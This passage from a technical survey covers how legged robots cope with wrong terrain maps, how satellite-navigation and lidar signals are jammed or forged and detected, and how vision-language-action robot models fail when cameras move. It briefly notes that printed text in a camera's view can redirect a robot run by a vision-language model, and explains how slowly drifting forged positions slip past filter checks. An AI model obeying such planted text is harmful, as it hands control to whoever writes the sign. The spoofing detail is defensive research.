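α = σ(g(b′))

b = f(b′) + α × e

RNN is a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory h from one time step to the next, and p is the proprioceptive data. Both f and g are small networks. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so α is a set of gates, one for each terrain feature. If a feature has the value 0.8, a gate of 0.9 adds 0.72 to the belief and a gate of 0.1 adds only 0.08. The height readings can still affect the belief when a gate is closed, because the recurrent network also receives e.

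The student could learn to discount only the kinds of error that it met in training. Miki and colleagues shifted the measured points sideways and changed their heights. Some errors affected single points, some affected all the points around one foot, and others lasted for a whole training run. They mixed three conditions:

| Condition | Share of training runs | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Small errors | 60% | A map in normal operation |
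| Large offsets around each foot | 30% | Position drift, or ground that gives way |
| Large errors at every point | 10% | Covered sensors or a failed map |

They also raised or lowered the readings over whole patches of ground, to imitate a walk from bare earth into vegetation or deep snow.

Suppose ANYmal steps onto snow that its map records as firm ground, but the layer that can carry its weight is 15 cm below the surface. The controller lowers a front foot to the mapped height, but the leg meets little resistance and keeps extending, and the inertial measurement unit registers the body tipping forward. In training, these readings occurred together mostly when the map was offset, so the gates on the height features move towards 0 and f(b′) supplies a lower estimate of the ground. The controller extends the leg until it meets support, then reaches lower from the start with the next foot.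 If the following steps land at the mapped height, the gates open again.

### The tests of 2022

Miki and colleagues took ANYmal up Mount Etzel in Switzerland, a hike of 2.2 km with 120 m of climbing over steep, slippery and overgrown ground. The robot reached the summit in 31 minutes, compared with the signposted 35 minutes for human walkers. It completed the whole route without falling in 78 minutes, compared with 76 in a hiking planner. One successful trip is little evidence of how often the controller would fail.

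The researchers also compared the controller with an earlier blind policy on wooden steps of different heights and on an obstacle course. The new controller climbed higher steps and moved faster because it lifted its feet before reaching an obstacle instead of after hitting it.

Other trials tested the robot with misleading or missing terrain data. A block of soft foam looked solid in the map, but after a foot sank into it, the student lowered its estimate of the terrain's height. A clear acrylic block was missing from the map but appeared in the student's reconstruction after the robot touched it. With its sensors covered, ANYmal could no longer prepare for stairs but still climbed them. These trials show that the belief changes in the intended direction after contact, but they do not measure how reliably.

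### Switching after the robot stumbles

*VB-Com* (Ren, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a system for the Unitree G1 and H1 humanoid robots, replaces the gradual gate with a choice between two complete policies, one that uses a height map and one that is blind. Each policy has a network trained to predict its future reward from proprioception alone. The robot normally uses the policy with the map. It switches to the blind policy when that policy's predicted reward is higher, or when the predicted reward falls sharply below its recent average.

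The second condition matters most because when a robot trips, both predictions drop together, and comparing them often fails to trigger a switch. The robots reached about 85% of their goals with the check for a sharp drop, and 48% without it.

In simulation, the robots had to cross gaps and hurdles and avoid obstacles at the hardest training level, while the researchers added increasing noise to the map.

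| Map noise | Goals reached, map policy | Goals reached, switching | Time in collision, map policy | Time in collision, switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.6% | 84.1% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 72.8% | 82.2% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| 70% | 55.4% | 82.5% | 6.1% | 2.1% |
| 100% | 48.7% | 84.8% | 6.9% | 2.6% |

The blind policy alone reached 83.8% of the goals and spent 2.6% of the time in collision. Switching therefore reached barely more goals than walking blind all the time, but it reduced collisions when the map was good. The map policy did poorly even without noise, probably because the map extended only 0.85 m ahead and the gaps were up to 0.8 m wide, which left almost no time to prepare a jump.

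Ren and colleagues also trained a single policy on the same noise they used in the test, and it reached 80.5% of the goals at full noise. It did better than the switching system at hurdles and worse at gaps. A robot that hits a hurdle still has ground under its feet, but one that steps into a gap has to recover before it falls.

### Checking the depth image before contact

A controller can sometimes detect a bad depth image before a foot lands. In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built such a check for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with one depth camera. Like Miki's team, they trained a teacher on exact terrain heights and a student on imperfect data. But they withheld the heights from the teacher in some training runs, so it also learned to walk without them.

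The student estimates each terrain feature and gives the estimate a variance v. Leaving out constants, its training penalty for an error d is:

penalty = ½ (d² / v + ln v)

For an error of 1, predicting a variance of 0.1 gives a loss of about 3.8, while predicting a variance of 1 gives a loss of 0.5. Training therefore teaches the student to output high uncertainty for images it tends to misread. A small network uses this uncertainty to compute a score between 0 and 1. When the score falls below 0.5, the robot stops using the camera. As with D'Angelo's drone, the threshold for returning to normal is higher, at 0.8. The gate is either fully open or fully closed because the teacher never trained on partly suppressed terrain data.

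In simulation with heavily corrupted images, the full system crossed 95% to 100% of test sections on rough ground, slopes and stairs. A version without the variance and the gate crossed 73% to 96%, and a version whose teacher had never practised walking blind crossed none. So most of the robustness came from a good blind gait to fall back on, and the gate added a smaller improvement.

The researchers tested the real robot by covering its camera, shining a flashlight at it, waving a mirror in front of it and corrupting its data in three other ways. The robot succeeded in 173 of 180 trials. A third of the trials only required it to stay in place, so its 113 successes in 120 walking trials are more informative. Five of the seven failures came from simulated motion blur on stairs. Blur may have caused the most failures because a blurred image still resembles an ordinary one and heavy blur was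 not among the main corruptions in training.

### Repairing a damaged image

Switching off a partly blocked camera discards the part of the image that is still good. *CAP* (2026) instead trains a recurrent network to reconstruct a clean depth image from a corrupted one, using recent images and the robot's movements. A second network processes proprioceptive data, and the controller always uses both networks' outputs. During training, the researchers sometimes deleted or scrambled the first network's output so that the controller would not depend on it.

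With heavily corrupted images in simulation, the controller completed 97.9% of its runs, averaged over stairs, platforms, gaps and hurdles. A system that switched between two branches completed 80.6% of its runs on stairs and none on the other three obstacles. That comparison favours *CAP*, because the switching system had trained with only ordinary sensor noise. The trials on a real G1 are better evidence that partial images are worth keeping. With part of the camera's view blocked, the robot succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 20 of 20 with a clear view.

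With the camera fully covered, the robot succeeded in only 5 of 20 trials, all five on stairs. In *STEP*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a similar division when they froze the depth image of a simulated Noetix E1 humanoid.

| Test | Stairs | High platform | Gap | Stepping stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *STEP*, simulation, frozen image | 100% up, 84.5% down | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
| *CAP*, real robot, covered camera | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | Not tested |

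When a robot's foot hits a stair riser, the controller can use that contact on the next step. A gap has nothing to touch, so proprioception can't detect it until the robot has stepped into it. The two tests gave different results for platforms, but they used different robots and platforms. One test also froze the camera image, which may still have shown the platform, while the other covered the camera so that it showed nothing.

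*STEP* also shows that a small timing error can matter a lot. Delaying the image by 20 milliseconds, in which a robot walking at 1 m/s travels 2 cm, cut an ordinarily trained controller's success at gaps to 19.4%. Lyu and colleagues also trained their full system to predict one sensor's data from the other's and to predict its own next internal state. With the same delay, it succeeded at 96.8% of the gaps. On the real robot, it completed 98 of 100 trials, 20 of which were backwards up and down stairs outside the camera's view. In one sequence, a foot hit the first step and then cleared the rest.

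### A clear picture of the wrong surface

Repairing or rejecting damaged images does not help when a clear image shows ground that is less solid than it looks. A sharp depth image of deep snow contains no artefact, so a check like *PROOF*'s would probably leave the gate open. The patch offsets in Miki's training address this case by teaching the student to compare the map with what the legs encounter.

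Singh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, examined the same conflict by having Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot walk across slushy snow on top of grass. Camera-only software classified the surface as snow, but it gave the robot's feet the support and grip of grass. *CART* combines camera, terrain and proprioceptive data into one internal representation, which moved from the group typical of snow to that of grass as Spot walked. The researchers found this change by analysing recordings afterwards, so the test does not show that the change improved Spot's walking on the snow.

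*CART* adjusts only the speed and height of the body and leaves the legs to an existing controller. In separate outdoor tests on grass, mud, gravel and mulch, it reduced the body's rocking by up to 22%. When the researchers masked all terrain data for short periods in simulation, *CART* reduced vibration in four of five runs and foot slip in three of five. The benefit is modest, but it suggests that contact data remain useful after the other sensors drop out.

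### Errors that touch cannot correct in time

A robot that starts correcting a misstep only after contact needs time to react and somewhere to put its next foot. In a fifth of a second, a robot travels 14 cm at 0.7 m/s, about the average speed in Ren's tests, and would travel 60 cm at 3 m/s. When a robot using *VB-Com* steps into a gap, it recovers by taking a longer step forward, but Ren and colleagues warn that this fails if there is no ground within reach.

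Cliffs are especially dangerous because the sensors sit so low. *ArtPlanner* (2023), a route planner for legged robots, works with sensors about half a metre above the ground. They cannot measure anything below the line of sight that just clears the cliff's edge. The planner fills these unmeasured cells with the highest ground that the line of sight allows, so the drop appears as a slope:

apparent slope = sensor height / distance to the edge

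From 5 m away, a vertical drop looks like a 10% slope, which a robot could easily walk down. From 1 m away, it looks like a 50% slope, but by then a fast robot may be unable to stop.

Miki and colleagues describe a related weakness in their controller. Where the map is missing data, the student policy tends to treat the ground as continuous, so the robot may step off an edge. They suggest that a controller that explicitly estimated its uncertainty could move more carefully or probe the ground with a foot. The robot in *LoComposition* did something similar on every step by holding a leg out in front, but this meant giving up a normal gait. A robot that probed only when its map was uncertain could walk normally the rest of the time.

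The learned checks are also weaker against unfamiliar faults. *PROOF*'s gate missed 3.1% of corrupted images when the corruption was of a kind used in training, but 24% when it was stripes or oval reflections, which were not in the training data. In *Beyond Egocentric Limits* (2025), a policy that combined the robot's own camera with a remote one relied too heavily on the remote view. It failed on a downward step when the remote signal dropped out, while a policy trained with such dropouts adapted.

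Heavy noise in training produces robust but cautious policies that struggle where a robot needs agility or exact footholds, according to *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026). Ren's noise-trained policy likewise never reached the hardest terrain level in training, although both the map policy and the blind policy did. A policy that has learned to rely less on its map is weakest on gaps and stepping stones, which require the most accurate terrain data.

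## Jammed and forged signals: satellite navigation and lidar

Snow, dust and position drift mislead a robot by accident, but an attacker can choose false readings that the robot's checks will accept. The attacker does not need access to the robot's computer, because a sensor must take in energy from outside to measure anything and usually cannot verify its source. A satellite navigation receiver accepts radio waves in the right format. A lidar cannot distinguish its own echo from other light that arrives while its receiver is open, as *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) points out. Forged satellite signals already affect aircraft every day, whereas the evidence on lidar attacks comes from experiments.

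### Lost signals and false signals

Satellite signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, distinguishes two kinds of interference. Jamming keeps a receiver from locking onto the satellites, which makes sensing incomplete. Spoofing makes sensing misleading by supplying counterfeit signals, from which the receiver computes a wrong position or time.

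A jammed receiver normally reports that it has no position, so a pilot or a program can switch to another method, but a spoofed receiver continues to report a position that looks normal. According to the European Commission (2025), some users, including in civil aviation, experience errors of hundreds of kilometres daily, often without realising it. EASA lists indirect symptoms such as clock shifts, false terrain warnings, and a ground speed that does not fit the airspeed.

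The US Army placed jammers around its White Sands range to drown out spoofed signals that could mislead civilian aircraft, according to UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash*. But jamming can also leave aircraft without a GPS position, which can be dangerous. RNT Foundation's *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain* (2026) reports that a medical flight hit a mountain in New Mexico in May 2026 while military jamming was active, killing two pilots and two nurses. The pilots had reported a GPS failure, but investigators have not yet determined the cause of the crash.

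### How common interference is

Most of the figures come from crewed aircraft, which broadcast their positions with an accuracy score from 0 to 11. When the scores of a group of aircraft in one area fall below 7, EASA treats this as a sign of jamming. A spoofed aircraft may broadcast a good score with a wrong position, so EASA also looks for pairs of positions that would require an impossible speed. Its list of mainly affected airspace regions had 43 entries for the week to 25 November 2026, including Ankara, Warsaw, Helsinki and Delhi.

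The airline association IATA recorded 67% more jamming and 193% more spoofing incidents in 2025 than in 2023, according to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*. EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, according to RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), a digest of an Aviation Week article.

The true numbers are much higher, but nobody knows by how much. The same digest quotes an estimate that spoofing is 50 times more frequent than reported. Workshop slides from ICAO (2026), the United Nations aviation agency, give a pilot reporting ratio of 2.6% to 8.1%, which would mean 12 to 38 events for each report. EASA guidance lets airlines leave harmless jamming unreported but asks them to report every spoofing event.

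The effects can outlast the interference. The ICAO slides include an analysis of 397 transatlantic flights that encountered spoofing over the Black Sea. About 10% still broadcast the lowest accuracy score when they entered oceanic airspace.

Airliners usually cope because they have a crew and other ways to navigate. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) describes a Finnair flight that broke off its approach to Kuopio because of interference, then landed on time from another direction. A small drone has fewer alternatives. *UK drone crash accident investigators highlight problem of Ligador signal interference* (Urban Air Mobility News) describes a 15.5 kg drone that was surveying a construction site when interference, which need not be deliberate, cut off its GPS signals and it crashed into a house.

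A false position can have causes other than an attack. In March 2025, one drone in a swarm of 540 over Durham climbed to 196 m, outside its permitted area, and fell into a hedge 50 m beyond the safety zone. The AAIB, Britain's air accident investigator, reports that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had caused wrong estimates of the drone's position and height.

### A false position that grows slowly

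A navigation filter can compare each satellite reading with a prediction from the inertial sensors, as the delivery robot's filter did with its range readings. Suppose the prediction has a variance of 1 m² and the satellite reading a variance of 4 m². The gain is then 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. The gap between a genuine reading and the prediction has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2 m. If a forged position jumps by 30 m, the gap is more than 13 standard deviations, so the filter rejects the reading.

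Now suppose the forged position starts at the true one and moves away by 0.1 m with each reading. Each time, the filter moves its estimate by a fifth of the gap. The gap stops growing once this correction equals the new offset:

0.2 × gap = 0.1

gap = 0.5 m

A gap of 0.5 m is less than a quarter of a standard deviation, so it looks like ordinary noise. After 300 readings, the forged position is 30 m from the truth and the estimate is within about half a metre of the forged position. The check fails because each prediction starts from an estimate that earlier false readings have already moved. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) derives formal conditions under which a forged position passes this kind of check. EASA's search for impossible speeds would also miss an offset that grows slowly.

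A better check averages the gap over time, because an attack keeps pushing it in the same direction. Without an attack, the average of 300 independent gaps has a standard deviation of about 0.13 m, so a constant gap of 0.5 m is almost four standard deviations from zero. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) tested a monitor that smooths the gaps, and it detected the attack in all 20 simulated runs at each of four speeds, from 2 to 20 cm per second. But the researchers set the alarm threshold so that 5% of runs without an attack would exceed it, which would be far too many for a delivery service. The survey *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) notes that weak and reflected signals also widen the gap, so the false-alarm rate could be higher in cities.

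A swarm of drones can instead detect forged signals by comparing the signals its members receive, which a single car or drone cannot do. Real satellites are so far away that their signals reach every drone from nearly the same direction, while signals from a nearby transmitter do not. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) bases a detection method on this difference, which depends on how far away the transmitter is, not on how far the attack shifts the drones' reported positions. In simulations where that shift grew by 1 m per second, the method detected 96% to 100% of attacks within a minute.

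Adding more sensors to the position estimate does not necessarily solve the problem. *Drift with Devil* (2020) simulated forged GPS signals on recordings of real drives, using localisation software that combined several sensors. The attack exploited moments when the software was vulnerable. Its success rate was over 97% for moving the car off the road and 91.3% for moving it into oncoming traffic. Because the attack was only simulated, the results do not show whether an attacker could keep forged signals on a moving car for long enough. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, calls keeping the signals on the target continuously the main bottleneck for GPS spoofing.

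### Signed satellite signals

In July 2025, Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, began offering a digital signature on its navigation data. EUSPA's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* says anyone can use it for free. A receiver that checks the signature can reject data that did not come from Galileo. A year later, manufacturers around the world were building the check into their products, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026).

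The signature covers the data but not the signals' arrival times. If someone records a genuine signal and retransmits it late, the signature is still valid but the measured distance is wrong. EUSPA acknowledges in its launch announcement, *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide*, that the service makes spoofing harder but does not prevent it. A second service will help receivers authenticate the distance measurement itself. Tests on satellites began in December 2025, and the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025) gives 2026 as the target for encrypting the necessary signal on the whole constellation.

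Neither service restores a signal that a jammer has overpowered. Aircraft will also be slow to benefit because certification takes a long time. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas laboratory says aviation-grade receivers use technology more than a decade old.

### False lidar returns

A false pulse that reaches a lidar earlier or later than the real echo puts a point in the wrong place. To make a false object appear, an attacker has to place many points in a recognisable shape, which requires predicting when the lidar will fire. Hiding a real object is easier, because the attacker only has to scatter its points so that no recognisable shape remains.

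The peer-reviewed paper *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) examined nine commercial lidars. Earlier studies of false objects had all used the same 2016 model. Sato's team could place more than 6,000 false points on that model, three times as many as needed to simulate a realistic car just ahead. It was the only lidar on which they could draw a shape of their choice.

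Manufacturers added two features to newer lidars to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with one another. Timing randomisation varies the interval between pulses, so an attacker cannot predict when the next pulse will come. Pulse fingerprinting gives each pulse a pattern, and the lidar ignores light that does not match it.

Randomisation defended well against false objects, but only with some detectors. The researchers used their measurements to simulate attacks on five copies of one object detector, each trained on different data.

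| Training data | False car detected, fixed timing | False car detected, randomised timing (average) |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |

The nuScenes version reported a car even when only ten of its points remained. A plausible reason is that the nuScenes lidar has only 32 beams, so the detector had learned to recognise cars from few points. Needing so few points makes the detector better at finding distant cars but also easier to fool.

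Randomising pulse timing was much less effective against attacks that hide objects, because these do not depend on predicting the pulses. In the area under attack, the researchers displaced 72% to 78% of the points on two older lidars, 25% to 91% on three newer ones with randomised timing, and only 2% on the one with fingerprinting.

### Tests on moving vehicles

In a second peer-reviewed study two years later, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested lidars on a human-driven car at up to 60 km/h on a private road. They used a roadside device to try to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane. They also developed an attack that defeats fingerprinting. In stationary tests on two lidars with this feature, it removed at least 96% of the points in the target area.

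The table gives the results at 60 km/h, counting each successful attack as a miss by the detector. The no-attack columns are calculated from the detection rates the researchers measured in normal driving.

| Distance to pedestrian | Randomised lidar: missed under attack | Randomised lidar: missed without attack | Fingerprinted lidar: missed under attack | Fingerprinted lidar: missed without attack |
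|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |

On the lidar with randomised timing, the attack hid the pedestrian almost completely until the car was 20 m away, the distance it needs to brake to a stop at that speed even if the driver reacts instantly. On the fingerprinted lidar, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time between 20 and 30 m with or without the attack, so the attack had no measurable effect at that range. The researchers attribute this to their device often failing to pick up the lidar's pulses, which they expect better equipment to solve.

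They then attacked a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware, a widely used open-source driving program. The vehicle normally stopped 7 m short of an inflatable car, but drove into it at up to 5 km/h when its lidar was under attack. In another test, it stopped for a nonexistent wall and stayed there as long as the attack continued. These tests show that the attacks can have physical consequences, but the vehicle had an older lidar without either protective feature and travelled at no more than 15 km/h.

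Sato and colleagues recommend stronger randomisation and fingerprinting, but more complex fingerprints would need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes. The lidar chip described in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC* instead picks new random parameters for every shot, so an attacker who knows the design still cannot predict them. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) presents a neural network for recovering the scene hidden by jamming. The network uses the full shape of the returning light because the finished point cloud of a jammed lidar is close to random noise.

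### Checking one sensor against another

An attack on lidar leaves the cameras and radar working, and forged satellite signals do not change what an inertial unit measures. Comparing sensors is therefore the most general defence, but the software has to work with the sensors that remain. The seven fused detectors that found almost nothing without lidar would probably gain little from their cameras if an attacker blinded the lidar.

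Sensors also disagree for harmless reasons. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a study of attacks that use ordinary mirrors to deflect lidar pulses, notes that a car reacting to every disagreement may brake needlessly. A jammed lidar is easier to recognise because its points form a distinctive random pattern. Sato and colleagues suggest that a car should detect this pattern and slow down, as an uncertain human driver would.

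Cameras can also check a satellite position. *Drift with Devil* proposes using lane markings as a safeguard, since a camera can detect that the car is leaving its lane even if the position estimate places it inside the lane. The markings do not show how far along the road the car is, and snow or glare can hide them. Attackers can also fool lane-keeping software. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an earlier demonstration that a patch on the road surface can make the software steer the car out of its lane before a driver could react.

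A drone can compare camera images with a stored map of the terrain, a method JPL has studied for a larger Mars helicopter. Jamming or spoofing satellite signals does not affect such a system, but it needs recognisable ground, which Ingenuity lacked on its last flight. Matching lidar data to a map has the same limitation, and lidar can itself be spoofed. In real-world tests, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used false lidar returns to shift a vehicle's estimate of its own position by 4.2 m or more, which is more than the width of a typical lane. Its successor, *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), notes that newer lidars with randomised pulses may resist the attack.

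### How realistic the threat is

Many researchers doubt that attacks on a single component would cause a crash. In a complete driving system, a false reading changes how the car moves only if it persists through sensor fusion, tracking and planning. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites a study in which attacks made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time but did not change how the car drove.

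*Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, 2026) describes simulated pedestrians who wore patterns designed to confuse a car's software. A single pedestrian failed to affect the car in any of ten runs, mainly because the pattern was in view too briefly. Two pedestrians moving in coordination made the car stop in up to half of the runs.

Real driving software can also block an attack by accident. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe an attack that makes software predict a false path for a parked car. Baidu's Apollo does not predict paths for objects that are barely moving, so the attack would have no effect on Apollo.

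The same survey covers 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, but researchers had tested only four of them against software that combines sensors. The other 55 may fail against such software. The survey also describes how later steps can make an error worse. A lidar attack may be unable to place a false car directly in front of the vehicle, because a convincing shape there needs many points. But if it places one farther away that seems to be moving into the vehicle's path, the prediction step can forecast an imminent collision, and the vehicle brakes hard.

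Someone who only wants to cause a crash has cheaper ways to do it than tracking a moving lidar with specialised equipment. Sato and colleagues think an attacker might instead want to damage public trust in self-driving cars, and making the cars stop could be enough to do that. Satellite interference, by contrast, can disrupt vehicles that nobody meant to target. A drone or robotaxi near a conflict zone can lose its position because of a transmitter aimed at military aircraft.

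## Robots run by vision-language models: moved cameras and misleading signs

A printed note can redirect a robot that uses a vision-language model, a neural network trained on large collections of images and text. The model may treat words in the camera's view as instructions. This attack needs no specialised equipment, unlike misleading a moving lidar. A more ordinary problem is a camera that someone has bumped or remounted. On a real robot arm, turning the camera by 15 degrees cut the success rates of two leading models by about three-quarters.

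### From an image and an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a vision-language model trained further on recordings of robot movements. It takes camera images and a text instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs commands for the robot's arm.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) describes how this works in OpenVLA, an openly available model. A vision network converts the image into lists of numbers, and a smaller network translates these into the form in which the language model receives words. The language model then processes the image and the instruction together. To let it output movements, the developers divided the range of each movement into 256 steps and gave each step a code, which replaced a rarely used word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. The model predicts the next code as it would predict the next word. For example,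 if a sideways movement can range from −5 to 5 cm, each step is about 0.4 mm, and code 192 moves the gripper 2.5 cm to the right.

A full command has seven numbers: three for displacement, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Other models, such as Physical Intelligence's π0, use a separate part of the network to produce a whole sequence of commands at once. In the real-robot tests in *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the arm carried out 20 commands per prediction at ten a second, so it moved for two seconds based on one image.

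The delivery robot's state estimator put the van 11.6 m away with a variance of 0.8. An engineer can check that distance with a tape measure, and the software can use the variance to reject an implausible reading. A VLA produces no such estimate. Its network must hold some information about where the bowl is, but in numbers without units or a stated uncertainty. If the gripper closes on empty air, developers cannot look up whether the model misplaced the bowl, misread the instruction or repeated a familiar movement. They have to change one input at a time and see what happens.

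### Changing one condition at a time

Fei and colleagues did this with ten models on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks in which an arm handles household objects. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts for four of the models.

| Condition changed | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera position | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
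| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise, such as blur or fog | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Layout of the objects | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

The tests changed only the camera that watches the robot from outside. The changes included moving it up to twice as far away, shifting it around the scene and turning it by 2 to 10 degrees. OpenVLA-OFT also has a camera on the arm's wrist, which kept its usual view. This probably explains why it did so much better than the version without a wrist camera. But π0 also takes images from several cameras and still fell to 15.8%, so having more than one view does not guarantee good performance.

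### Evidence that the models replay movements

Rewording the instruction did comparatively little harm. To test whether this was because the models understood language well, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all. Its success rate barely changed on the group of tasks that involve picking out a particular object. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the recorded examples they analysed, the robot carried out the original task. In one, they asked for the butter and the robot picked up the soup.

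The models were also sensitive to the target's position. For five of them, adding other objects to the table lowered success only slightly, while moving the target lowered it sharply. The researchers conclude that the models rely on fixed links between what the camera shows and how the arm should move. Such a model can succeed without locating the target if the target is in its usual place. Moving the camera breaks these links because it changes how the scene looks.

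The models did use the camera images, however, rather than just repeating recorded movements. When every image was black, success fell to nearly zero. When only the outside view was black, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts.

LIBERO itself encourages this habit. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, with 90 million parameters, that could not process language. It scored at or near the best reported results on LIBERO. If the scene usually reveals the task, training does little to make a model use the instruction, just as it did little to make the fused detectors use their cameras. The experiments therefore show what the models learned from this data, and the same designs might learn something else from more varied data.

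### Newer models and a real arm

The problem persists in newer models. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs, including π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, with 22 kinds of disturbance in simulation. Success rates fell from between 79% and 97% to between 40% and 63%. Covering 10% to 40% of the image did the most damage, reducing success rates to an average of a third of their normal level. The effect of other disturbances varied by model. Under the strongest motion blur, π0.5 kept 0.5% of its normal success rate, while TBD-VLA kept about 68%.

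Adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 0.5% of normal, which suggests that this model does not ignore language entirely. Five of the other models kept at least 60% of their normal success rates. OpenVLA-OFT may respond to a familiar sentence as a whole without using the name of the object in it.

*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested for memorised positions more directly, with three VLAs and three models that also predict how the scene will change. When the researchers hid part or all of the target object in the images, the models still succeeded in 81% to 93% of attempts. This could mean that the models were robust or that they reached for the place where the object usually is, so the researchers put a different object there. The best of the six models, π0.5, then succeeded in only 22% of attempts, compared with 97% normally.

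They repeated some of the tests on a real robot arm, with one camera mounted off the arm and one on its wrist. The table gives the success rates of π0.5 and LaWAM, one of the predictive models, over ten trials per condition.

| Condition | π0.5, pick and place | π0.5, move an object | LaWAM, pick and place | LaWAM, move an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Outside camera black | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
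| Target hidden from the outside camera only | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Another object in the target's usual place | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside camera late by one planning cycle | 20% | 100% | 30% | 40% |

With so few trials, differences of 20 or 30 points may be due to chance, but most of the drops are far larger. The wrist camera worked normally throughout, but these models, like the fused detectors, could not fall back on the unaffected sensor. Late images did less harm in the task with fewer stages.

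### Recovering the loss

Li and colleagues trace the sensitivity to camera position to a mismatch between input and output. The image shows the scene from the camera's position, but the commands are relative to the robot's base. Converting one to the other requires the camera's orientation, which is not among the inputs, so the network learns a conversion that suits the cameras it trained with. Suppose the camera then swings 15 degrees around the base. The old conversion sends a 20 cm reach in a direction that is 15 degrees off, and the gripper misses by:

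2 × 20 × sin 7.5° ≈ 5.2 cm

The robot can try to correct this from later images, but they go through the same faulty conversion.

Their remedy, CamVLA, makes the network output two things: the movement as it appears from the camera, Δp_camera, and the camera's orientation relative to the base, R. Ordinary geometry then gives the command:

Δp_base = R × Δp_camera

The formula does not include the camera's position because a movement is the difference between two points, and a shift of the camera affects both equally. When the camera was turned by 15 degrees, the network's 9.4-degree error in estimating the camera's orientation affected the movement, but its 27 cm error in estimating the position did not.

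The researchers added CamVLA to two existing models and tested them on five household tasks with a real arm. Each figure averages 300 attempts.

| Camera turned by | π0 | π0 with CamVLA | GR00T N1.7 | GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 63.3% | 79.0% | 64.7% | 80.7% |
| 5° | 53.3% | 68.0% | 52.0% | 72.3% |
| 10° | 39.3% | 55.3% | 35.7% | 53.0% |
| 15° | 16.0% | 29.3% | 14.7% | 33.0% |

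CamVLA roughly doubled the success rate at 15 degrees, but the models still lost about 60% of their normal performance. In simulation, when the training views were 45 degrees apart, CamVLA succeeded in 21.2% of attempts with its own estimate of the camera's orientation and only 26.3% with the true orientation. Most of the remaining loss therefore came from images that looked unfamiliar. These tests also left out wrist cameras, which might have made the models less sensitive to camera movement. Engineers can compare CamVLA's orientation estimate with a measurement, although the estimate comes without an uncertainty.

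More varied training data can produce larger gains. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 recordings with different camera positions, lighting, backgrounds, objects, wording and image noise. The model improved most on tests that resembled the new recordings. Its score with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, and the camera angles in training differed from those in the test by only 5 degrees. The recordings did not vary the arm's starting pose, and the score on tests that changed this pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

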